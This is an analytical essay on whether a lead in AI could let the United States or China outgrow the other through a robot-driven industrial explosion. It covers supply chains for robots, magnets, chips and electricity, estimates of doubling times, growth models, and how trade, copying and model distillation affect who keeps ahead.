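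Robots are still a tiny part of industry. The world's new installations are worth about $16.7 billion a year, or 0.1% of manufacturing value added, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). The car industry is a better guide to how many robots a country could soon make, because Kokotajlo expects the first large robot factories to be converted car plants. China made 34.8 million motor vehicles in 2025, about three times as many as the United States, and many Chinese electric car companies already make robots.

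### Is China a secondary player in robots?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) calls China a "secondary player" in industrial robotics. Japanese and European companies have about 85 percent of the market for traditional industrial robots, the strong, precise arms that weld car bodies. No Chinese company has more than 2 percent, according to *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics*.

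The 85 percent is a share of revenue, and lower Chinese prices mostly explain why it seems at odds with the federation's figures. Those figures show that Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or about a third of the world's new robots. If both sources counted the same machines, the average Chinese robot would sell for little more than a third as much as a foreign one.

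Chinese robot makers are weakest in the most demanding work. They supply only 31 percent of the robots in China's car factories, but 80 percent in food and drink and nearly all in textiles, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. They also have about 90 percent of the home market for mobile robots and collaborative robots, which are smaller machines that work safely beside people, according to The Robot Report.

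The foundation is right about who earns the money, but an industrial explosion would depend more on where the factories are. Foreign robot makers have manufactured in China for years and helped build up its suppliers. The country where a company has its headquarters also does not always match the country of its owner. KUKA, one of the four largest robot makers, is based in Germany but belongs to Midea, a Chinese appliance company.

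China leads in making humanoid robots, but relies partly on American technology to build and train them. It made 12,800 in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The robots still do simple jobs, and the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says they are only half as efficient as people. Most of the major Chinese companies use Nvidia's products in some way. Nvidia's small Jetson computers go inside the robots, and its software simulates the worlds in which they practise. American export controls have not focused on these computers so far, but that could change.

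The dependence on software would probably end once China had AI good enough to write its own, but the chips would be harder to replace.

American companies depend on China at least as heavily for robot bodies. Morgan Stanley estimates, according to Rhodium Group, that the parts for a version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid cost $46,000 and would cost $131,000 if none came from China. Even the higher price might be affordable, because on the assumptions Binder used, a robot replacing labour at $30 an hour around the clock would earn it back in six months. It would be harder to find enough non-Chinese parts for millions of robots. The Foundation for American Innovation says most major components are available from the United States or its allies, but it is describing a market that needs a few hundred thousand robots a year.

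### What machines need to build more machines

An industry that expands by itself needs more of every input each time it doubles, and a single missing input can hold up the whole expansion.

| Input | Who controls it | How long a substitute would take |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and magnets | China | About eight years for a new mine |
| Electricity | Each country has its own, but China has more to spare | The US will be short until about 2030 |
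| The most accurate machine tools | Mainly Japan and Germany | Probably years, but nobody has a good estimate |
| Precision robot parts | Japan and Germany, with China catching up | China took about six years to supply a third of its own needs for one key part |
| Advanced chips | The US, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | China may need until the 2030s |
| Simpler chips | Both sides, with China at 40 percent of production | Neither side would have to start from nothing |

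China's strongest hold is on magnets. Most robots have powerful, compact motors whose magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China refines nearly all of the world's supply of two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, which help the magnets keep working when hot. Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including these two, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

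In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. Companies anywhere in the world would have needed its permission to trade a magnet or product containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese dysprosium or terbium. China suspended the controls for a year after a trade deal with the United States, and on November 9, 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China has also suspended restrictions on selling other critical minerals to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

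The eight-year figure for a new mine is the International Energy Agency's average for projects outside China. A government in a hurry might take less time, since it could waive permits and pay for several mines at once. But an AI lead that lasted only months would still end long before the first ore arrived. Stockpiles would help for a while, but a ten-year supply at today's rate of use would run out in under three and a half years if use doubled every year.

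Electricity is a problem mainly for the United States. Rhodium Group expects equipment backlogs, long queues for grid connections and slow permits to limit new supply through 2030. Solar power would be the quickest way around this, but China dominates solar manufacturing too. It made 833 gigawatts of solar cells in 2025, more than the 647 gigawatts of solar power added worldwide that year.

A growing industry also needs machine tools, partly to make more machine tools. China makes more of them than any other country, but it still imports the most accurate ones. Its advantage is making almost anything quickly. Three provinces have about 80 percent of the computer-controlled machining shops that Michael tracked in China, and most of the shops' work is for orders of fewer than 50 pieces. Such shops would be very useful to an AI that kept changing its robots' designs.

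Precision parts show how quickly China can catch up. A robot's joint contains a reducer, a compact gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Almost every robot maker once bought its reducers from two Japanese companies. China's share of one important type was negligible in 2018, but by about 2024 Chinese companies supplied more than 35 percent of the reducers of that type used in robots assembled in China, according to EVSINT's *Industrial Robot Reducer Comparison* (2026). Rhodium cites an investment firm's view that the leading Chinese supplier now matches the best foreign quality, but EVSINT, which sells robots itself, says that supplier matches only mid-range Japanese products.

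China has made less progress with the special ball screws that position a robot precisely. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of them, according to MERICS. The allies could also expand some production quickly. Harmonic Drive Systems, one of the two Japanese reducer companies, is using only half its capacity, so it could double its output without building a factory.

The two sides are most evenly matched in chips, because each is strong in a different kind. A humanoid robot needs around a thousand simple chips to control its motors, sense its surroundings and manage its power. China made 40 percent of the world's simpler chips in 2025, and Rhodium Group expects it to have about half of the world's capacity for them by the end of the decade. China is much weaker in the advanced chips that run AI. TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips is more than 11 times the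 combined capacity of Huawei and SMIC for their best ones, and two South Korean companies and one American company make practically all of the fast memory that AI chips use.

The United States could make this worse for China. China still buys about three-quarters of its chipmaking equipment from foreign companies, and a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop repairing advanced machines already in Chinese factories. China might respond by cutting off the magnets and metals those companies need.

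Each side can therefore delay the other for years. China would probably cope better with a complete break in trade, since Rhodium considers it the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything itself. But China would be short of advanced chips, so it would have fewer AIs to run its factories.

### What if America's allies count too?

The comparison below sets China at 100 on each measure. It assumes that the European Union installed about 60,000 robots in 2025, because The Robot Report gives 67,800 for 2024 and *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations fell by 11 percent the next year.

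| Measure (China = 100) | United States | United States, European Union and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | 62 | 139 |
| Electricity demand, 2025 | 43 | about 80 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 11 | 38 |

With these allies, the United States goes from well behind China in manufacturing to well ahead. It nearly closes the gap in electricity, but China still installs more than twice as many robots. Adding South Korea would raise the group's robot installations to only 47 percent of China's. Rhodium Group compares China with a larger bloc that also includes Britain, Canada, Taiwan, Australia, Mexico and a few others. It finds that the bloc dominates chips and cloud computing, while China dominates raw materials and devices such as phones, drones and robots.

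But an alliance is much harder to direct than a single country. The United States has only 45 percent of the manufacturing in the three-member group, so other governments would have authority over most of the factories. Those governments might not want to help the United States build an economy that would soon be much larger than theirs.

Their companies would also lose a great deal by cutting off China. Foreign suppliers sold it about 159,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the United States, the European Union and Japan installed at home. Those sales rose by 27 percent that year, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Rhodium imagines a future in which the United States takes its partners for granted, tries to coerce them and is isolated by 2035. The United States should probably count on only part of the bloc's capacity.

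### What would superintelligent design make obsolete?

Superintelligence might invent machines so much better than today's that some of the existing industrial base would hardly matter. Little research has addressed this directly, but some parts of the base look much more likely to stay useful than others.

Power stations, refineries, chemical works and ports would probably stay valuable the longest. Any new machine would need energy and purified materials, and large plants take a long time to build. Chip factories would also keep their value, because they are among the hardest things to replace and the AI runs on chips.

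China's lead would matter more in some heavy industries than in others. In steel, it would start to matter only when robots were building factories and power lines on an enormous scale. China makes about half of the world's steel, around 12 times as much as the United States. But a hundred million robots weighing 70 kilograms each would total 7 million tonnes, less than a tenth of what American steelworks produce in a year.

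Most of today's robots would probably lose their value quickly, because they are fixed in place and repeat one task, while a more capable robot could do that task and many others. Their makers' skill in precision might lose value too. Collaborative robots are on average 2.6 times less precise than traditional ones, but Michael notes that AI can compensate for less precise hardware. For example, a robot that can see a bolt and correct its aim does not need a perfectly precise arm. The Foundation for American Innovation considers these cheaper robots a useful guide to future AI-driven ones, and China is already strong in them. If the foundation is right, better AI would reduce the value of what Japan and Germany contribute to the American side.

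China's dominance in magnets might not last either. Electric motors without rare earths already exist, though they are usually heavier or less powerful for their size. Superintelligence might improve these motors or find better ways to refine rare earths. The leader could change a design in days, but it would still need factories to make the new motors. A rival with weaker AI would find it harder to work around a lack of advanced chips, because people have already spent decades and enormous sums looking for simpler ways to make them.

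Even obsolete machines would be useful at the beginning. An old lathe can cut the parts for a better one, and Binder estimated that an automated economy could double in about a year using production methods no more advanced than those of 2017. China's larger industrial base would therefore help it most in the first few rounds of growth, before new designs replaced much of its original equipment.

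## How fast industry could grow, and when a head start beats a larger base

A head start from leading in AI can make up for a smaller industrial base if factories and robots multiply fast enough. If they double in number every year, a country that begins a year before its rival makes up for having half as many. A one-year head start offsets only a 7 percent larger rival base if doubling takes ten years. Estimates of the doubling time range from days to several years.

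### How fast people could scale up robot production

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that ordinary engineers and managers, rather than superintelligent AI, still run the factories, and it leaves out robots that build robots. It therefore describes the first few years of a build-up better than the later ones.

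| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since companies already use them for inspection and security.

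Robots that could replace most manual workers would sell far faster than any of these, so Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same boost today would make the output of four-legged robots double every 5 to 8 months, and that of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. These comparisons could understate growth, because demand for capable robots might exceed any wartime demand, or overstate it, because wartime governments can order whole industries to change what they make.

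Output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Building a factory takes 6 to 9 months in China at best, and more often 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is faster, taking 6 to 10 months in the United States. To make 10 million humanoid robots a year, the world would need floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories and 40,000 to 120,000 people to staff it. The car industry already operates on a larger scale than this.

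Precision gearboxes would run short first. Each humanoid in the study's parts list needs six of one type and four of another, and the world makes only about 3 million of the first and 2 million of the second a year. If all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times current humanoid output. However, gearboxes are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

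If demand took off at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Binder assumes that a robot working around the clock replaces about four people, so a year's output of ten million would match 40 million workers, or a third of China's factory workforce. But people would carry out this build-up, and the country that builds factories fastest would do best at it.

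### How fast machines could multiply on their own

Growth could speed up further once robots do the work of building robots, but only if they build enough of them. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express the condition as a number much like the reproduction number of a disease:

P = (r / δ) × e^(Ka)

Here r is the number of new robots that each robot accounts for in a year, and δ is the share of robots that wear out in a year. The last factor lets each robot become more productive as the total stock, a, grows. The robot population sustains its own growth only when P is above 1. If robots last five years on average, a fifth wear out each year. Without the last factor, each robot must then account for more than 0.2 new ones a year for the population to grow, and about 0.9 for it to double in a year. Zaccone and colleagues find that the date when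 robots would outnumber people varies enormously with the assumptions, but that the threshold of P = 1 is more robust.

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two ways. American factories produce about half the value of their own buildings and equipment each year, so they could reproduce themselves in two years. Running them day and night under superhuman management might cut this to a year or less. The second method compares a robot's price with the value of its work. A $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. But someone also has to build the factories that make the robots, and building them quickly costs more, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Replacing human designers and managers with AI lowers it to about one year.

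In their appendix, they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", a more cautious estimate than their headline figure of a year. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years as they spread.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) did the calculation in much more detail, industry by industry. Even after he added construction delays, worn-out equipment and more expensive mining to his model of a fully automated economy, the economy still doubled in 9 to 14 months, depending on how hard the factories ran. When people consumed a realistic share of the output, doubling took 14 to 26 months. He got similar results for other rich countries.

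Those figures describe an economy that already consists mostly of the industries that make machines. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few foundries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models the transition, assuming robots and AI can do all the work from the first day. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities grow slowly because power stations are expensive and already make up a large part of the economy. With half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of six months, utilities take 4.3 years to double and only another 2.3 years to double again. Converting existing car plants and offices to other uses saves a few months at most, because most of them are either still needed or the wrong kind of building.

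The economy could also grow faster than today's methods allow. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, the central estimate of the economy's doubling time falls to between four and eight months if it can use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production method from any period since 1947. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise suggests that the number of robots could double in months, even if the existing robots' earnings had to pay for all the new ones.

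| What doubles | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots (Davidson and Hadshar) | Today's technology, run by AI | About a year |
| Utilities (Binder, Part 2) | First doubling, starting from today's economy | About 4 years |
| Whole automated economy (Binder, Part 1) | Today's methods, nearly everything reinvested | 9 to 14 months |
| Whole automated economy (Binder, Part 3) | Better use of known methods | 4 to 8 months |

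These estimates describe different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Growth would start slowly while countries built the right industries, then settle at a doubling every year or so, and could speed up as methods improved. Chips are probably the weakest point. A reader of Part 1 objected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be tricky with today's technology, and might be the main limit on growth. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of all equipment to hold the economy back, but admitted he hadn't studied them in detail.

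### How learning would speed growth up

Growth should speed up as manufacturers learn, with the growth rate doubling each time the cost of making a robot halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are about three for the economy as a whole, one to ten for chemicals, two to ten for energy, and only 0.2 for computer chips, a famous exception. The only estimate for robots, one doubling, comes from an investment firm that did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settled on a range of one to five.

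Suppose the first doubling of the number of robots takes a year, and learning doubles the growth rate after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5 years and the three after that take 0.75 years. These nine doublings multiply the number of robots by 512 in 5.25 years. Without learning, they would take nine years. The total depends heavily on how fast learning raises the growth rate. The nine doublings would take about two years if the rate doubled after each one, and seven years if it doubled after every five.

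Suppose the number of robots first doubles in three years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The tenth doubling would then take about two days. All the doublings together would take six years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on), at which point the number of robots would be infinite, so some physical limit has to slow growth before then.

Living things give a rough idea of how fast industry might be able to double. In good conditions, rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Some duckweeds, small floating plants, can double their mass in under 48 hours. Davidson and Hadshar give most weight to animals with brains, because machines that rebuild a whole economy have to do complicated things, so they estimate a minimum doubling time of days or weeks.

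Davidson and Hadshar also checked whether growth would reach the Earth's physical limits first. A twentieth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times as many as people had ever made. On a typical learning curve, doubling times would fall to hours before the robot population got that large. This extrapolates very far from the costs of a few industries, and they warn that one slow-learning part of the system, such as power stations or mines, could slow everything else. But a contest between two countries would probably be decided within the first few doublings, where the evidence is better.

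Research, like practice, could speed up growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI did all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Better technology made research more productive, and higher output funded more research. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years. But researchers can split a problem into only so many parts that can be worked on at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that most growth models ignore this limit, though it still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually.

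### Why many economists expect no explosion

Most economists expect much slower growth than this. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, until 2100. The survey gave them information about growth in the 20th century but none about advanced AI, so it is poor evidence of what would happen if machines could do all the work.

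Davidson looked further back, over the past 10,000 years, during which growth sped up repeatedly because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. The acceleration stopped around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Machines that could do human work might restart it, because an economy could again turn its output into more workers. Davidson concluded that growth above 30 percent a year was plausible this century but far from certain.

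Economists have a better argument than extrapolation. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and production may be similar, because a factory with a million robots and no electricity makes nothing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model of the economy on this idea. It combines the output of every task, Yᵢ, into total output, Y:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

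The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if output in some tasks is infinite. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and take the mental work that people now do to be a third of the economy. With those values, GDP would rise by less than a fifth even if AI became infinitely productive at all of that work.

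In their simulations, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if machines keep improving and taking over tasks as they have across American business since 1950. If every machine instead improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that growth can't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

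Growth in the model explodes once machines can do everything, so the model doesn't contradict Binder. The disagreement is about when machines will take over the last essential tasks. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed the economic theory and found that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, even if they did none of the research.

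It also matters which tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten, playing professional sport, calming a confused patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with building robots and factories. GDP might therefore grow slowly while the output of machines, power stations and drones doubled every year. In a contest between countries, the drones would matter more than GDP.

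Suppose that people must still do 5 percent of the tasks in the factories themselves. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making machines infinitely good at the other 95 percent multiplies output by only 3.6. Binder thinks output could rise 20-fold. The main difference is that the formula holds the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, whereas Binder assumes that displaced workers will move into them. That seems right over several years but not over a few months, because an accountant can't become an electrician that quickly.

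A bottleneck like this would favour the country with the larger base. If growth stopped at 20 times the starting level in both countries, the leader would get there first, but the rival would end up with more industry because it started with more. The leader needs growth to continue or to use its advantage before the rival catches up.

### When a head start beats a larger base

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. In it, two countries, a leader and a rival, neither trade with nor copy each other. Once a country's robot economy starts, its industry doubles every T months. The rival's industrial base is r times as large as the leader's, but its robot economy starts L months later.

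While the rival waits, the leader's industry grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). To be ahead when the rival starts, it needs 2^(L/T) to be greater than r, which means

L > T × log₂(r)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the leader needs to match the rival's larger base. The leader has to complete them before the rival starts, because after that both countries grow at the same speed and the ratio between them stays the same. If the rival's base is eight times as large, the leader needs three doublings, which take three years if industry doubles every year and three months if it doubles every month.

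China's actual advantages over the United States are mostly smaller than that. The table shows the head start the United States would need to overcome each one.

| China's advantage | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1.6 times | 8 months | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| Electricity, 2.3 times | 14 months | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| Robots installed each year, 9 times | 38 months | 19 months | 3 months |

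Manufacturing and electricity are probably better measures of the industrial base than robots, because today's robots would soon become obsolete. On those measures, the United States would need a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months to offset China's larger base if industry doubled every year. Its best AI models were about half a year ahead of China's in mid-2026, and China might need nine months or more to reach the current American level, so the American lead is close to the one required. The United States would probably be ahead if industry doubled every six months, and China would probably be ahead if it doubled every three years.

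The base matters less than one might expect because each doubling halves the rival's remaining advantage. Part 2 of Binder's series has a similar result. Cutting the starting investment in a new robot economy by a factor of 130, from 13 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent, only lengthens the time total output takes to double from about five years to about twelve.

A head start in industry depends not only on the lead in AI but also on how quickly each country can build factories once its AI is good enough. Suppose American AI is nine months ahead, and China takes nine months to build its first robot factories once its AI is ready. If the United States needs two years to build factories on new sites, China starts making robots six months earlier. If the United States converts car plants instead, in 6 to 10 months, it starts 8 to 12 months before China. The choice between new sites and old car plants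 could therefore matter more than the lead in AI. Either country could also build factories before its AI was ready, at the risk of building the wrong kind.

The countries may not grow at the same speed either. Better AI should help the leader design machines that multiply faster. If the machines double every six months instead of every year, the leader needs only half the head start to make up for its smaller base. This holds even if the rival matches that speed as soon as it starts, because the leader's gain depends on how many doublings it completes before then.

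If the leader's industry always grew faster than its rival's, it would eventually overtake the rival even without a head start, but this might take a long time. If the leader started with an industrial base one-eighth the size of its rival's and doubled it every six months while the rival took twelve, it would catch up in three years. If the leader took nine months to double instead, catching up would take nine years. The leader probably couldn't keep its methods secret for nine years.

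The rival might also grow faster. Binder found no reliable data for China, but he expects an automated Chinese economy to grow somewhat faster than an American one, because Chinese production now uses more labour per machine. China might also reinvest more of its output. Suppose the United States starts a year before China and doubles its industry every twelve months, while China starts with 1.6 times as much industry as the United States started with and doubles it every nine months. The United States would be 25 percent ahead when China starts, and China would pass it about a year later.

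Davidson's example of a single company is a good check on the formula. In a Forethought article, he imagined that an AI company had sole control of the best AI and had bought $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion. To outgrow everyone else in the nine months before someone caught up, the company would have to double its capital every month, which would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. The formula gives almost the same doubling time, about 1.04 months, because making up a 400-fold difference takes 8.6 doublings.

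If capital doubled every year, the company would need a head start of more than eight and a half years, so Davidson bet against it, though he later found it more plausible. A country would need a much shorter head start. If it starts with a quarter of the world's capital, the rest of the world has only three times as much, and a nine-month head start would be enough if its capital doubled every 5.7 months. That doubling time is within Binder's range of four to eight months, which applies only after a country has built up the right industries.

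### When growth keeps speeding up

With a constant doubling time, a country that is slightly ahead stays slightly ahead. This changes if growth keeps speeding up. Davidson's case for one country outgrowing the world starts from a simple equation for superexponential growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k sets the overall speed. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The reasoning is that a larger economy can make more machines, pay for more research and learn more from its own production. If countries share nothing, the larger one keeps pulling further ahead, and in Davidson's article it eventually produces more than 99 percent of world output.

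A lead of a month or two can then decide the winner. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes a year. The second takes six months and the third three months, so by this equation its output becomes infinite after 24 months. A rival with 1.6 times the industry needs only 15 months (24/1.6) from its own start. If it starts nine months after the leader, the two are level from then on. The next table shows what happens if the rival starts a month earlier or later. Each number is the leader's industry divided by the rival's, 22 months after the leader began.

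| Leader's head start | Steady doubling every year | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 9 months | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 10 months | 1.11 | 1.5 |

With steady growth, two extra months turn a tie into an 11 percent advantage. If growth is superexponential, the same two months take the leader from half the rival's size to 50 percent larger than the rival, and the gap is still widening.

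A small change in the size of the base can also change which country wins. A rival with 1.6 times the leader's industry would be level if it started nine months late, and a rival with twice the leader's industry would be level if it started 12 months late. With a ten-month head start, the United States would therefore win under the estimate that China has 1.6 times its industrial capacity, but lose under the estimate that China has twice as much.

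The equation overstates how quickly this would happen, because it assumes that the growth rate doubles each time output doubles, which is the fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range. If the growth rate doubled only after every three doublings of output, a ten-month head start would still put the leader in front. But the leader would need about four years to become 50% larger than its rival, and its output would have to grow to more than 150 times its original level. The rival would therefore have much more time to respond.

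Growth could not accelerate forever, either. Trammell and Korinek show that when production needs something in fixed supply, such as land, superexponential growth turns into ordinary exponential growth. That growth could still be very fast. If land accounts for 5 percent of production, output grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. Two countries with equally good technology would then grow at the same rate, so the ratio between their outputs would stop changing. How unequal they ended up would depend on how long growth had accelerated before then.

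The forecasts are far too imprecise to show which country would win under these conditions. Estimates of the American lead in AI range from about two months to eleven. In the superexponential example, the United States needs a head start of nine months if manufacturing is the right measure of China's advantage, and almost fourteen if electricity is. A delay of a few months in getting permits or gearboxes could decide which country comes out ahead.

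## Whether trade and copying would let other countries keep up

Other countries could share in a leader's growth by trading with it or copying its technology. In his Forethought article, Davidson raises four objections to his own case that the country ahead in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. They concern trade, the fact that no country makes everything it needs, copying, and the precedent a winner would set. He thinks he can answer all but the one about copying.

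### Why a leader needs more than half of world output

If growth is superexponential, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. But countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, because each can use the others' machines and materials. The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If every country got the same AI at once and the United States traded with nobody, the others could trade among themselves, and their combined economy, with 75 percent of world output, would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country can outgrow the rest of the world only once it has more than half of world output.

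He doubts that the United States could gain a majority of world output by bargaining with other countries one at a time. If the talks failed, its share would shrink towards zero, so it would have little leverage. The obvious fair deal would also split the gains so that each country's share stayed the same. A century of trade has not given the United States a majority.

A lead in AI might greatly increase a country's share of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and Davidson asks what a similar gain would do for the United States. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's combined. If that ratio grew eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce 8/11 of the world total, or a little over 70 percent. The table repeats the calculation for China and for manufacturing, which is a better measure of who can build machines.

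| Country and measure | Share now | Gain on the rest of the world needed to reach half | Share after an eightfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GDP | 25% | 3 times | 73% |
| China, GDP | 20% | 4 times | 67% |
| United States, manufacturing | 17% | 4.9 times | 62% |
| China, manufacturing | 28% | 2.6 times | 76% |

The British comparison is weak evidence. Britain's rise took 400 years and involved conquering an empire, and the United States and Germany then copied its methods and caught up. An AI leader would have much less time. If US industry doubled every year while the rest of the world stood still, the United States would need 19 months to go from 25 percent of world output to 50 percent. Current estimates put the US lead in AI at two to eleven months. If US industry doubled every six months, the country would need nine or ten months, which is within that range.

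An alliance might not need an AI lead. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5 percent of world output. They look weaker in manufacturing, where the United States, the European Union and Japan together have only about 39 percent. But the leading side needs more than half only if everyone else trades as one bloc. With 40 percent, it could outgrow two rival blocs of 30 percent each.

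### What cutting off trade would cost

A country with more than half of world output could stop trading and still outgrow the others, but it would lose a lot by doing so. For example, no country can make advanced chips alone, so the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography before it could expand chip production.

Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce more than half of the world's output, so it would be on course to outgrow the rest of the world. It might win a trade deal just by threatening such a break. The deal would spare everyone the loss and let the United States pull ahead anyway. Davidson finds it especially plausible that the United States could instead withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never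 fell.

Whether a government would accept a sudden break depends on how fast industry is growing. If output falls to a third, it has to double about 1.6 times to recover. That takes seven weeks if industry doubles every month, which might seem worth it for lasting dominance. If industry doubles every year, recovery takes 19 months, and few governments would survive such a long depression.

The loss might also fall unevenly. Suppose the United States has 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while other countries lose only one-third of theirs. The American share drops to 43 percent, and the United States has given up its majority. This could easily happen in a break with China, which is closer to self-sufficient.

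Foreign companies with rare skills could demand a large share of the profits. In their 2025 exchange, Davidson told Kokotajlo that ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and work with the second-best one. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would get around such a refusal, perhaps by buying ASML, hiring away its staff, outbidding it for its suppliers' parts or stealing its data. Davidson replied that companies like ASML keep their secrets on offline machines and in people's heads, and that even with the suppliers' help, replacing ASML's factories would take many months. An AI company with only a six-month lead would probably have to pay what ASML asked.

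### Would the winners turn on each other?

If 100 people had equal shares of the world economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives four reasons they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together. They might use AI to make promises they could not break. Finally, the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government the most convincing.

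The argument from government does not apply to an alliance, and America's allies would have particular reason to worry. The United States produces 25 percent of world output, just under half of the bloc's 50.5 percent. A small gain from AI would give it a majority within the bloc, and it could then drop its allies just as the bloc had dropped China. The allies might therefore insist on their own access to the best AI before joining, which would make the technology harder to keep secret.

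### How technology gets out

Copying is usually easier than inventing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed. Davidson thinks the same could happen after AGI, but this is the part of his argument he is least sure about.

Some knowledge spreads because companies publish it. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computation. Davidson thinks even this graph made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek later copied and improved American training methods for its R1 model.

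Selling access to a model lets rivals train their own models on its answers. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only six weeks earlier. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers replied that there was no good evidence for the charge, and that some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3, Moonshot's model. A country's lead looks harder to keep whether some of a new model's ability can reach a rival within weeks, as the charge implies, or Moonshot came close to the best American models without this kind of help.

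Spies and hackers can steal what companies neither publish nor sell. Davidson thinks both are hard to stop but guesses they account for only a small part of the technology that spreads. The big exception would be the theft of a finished model's weights.

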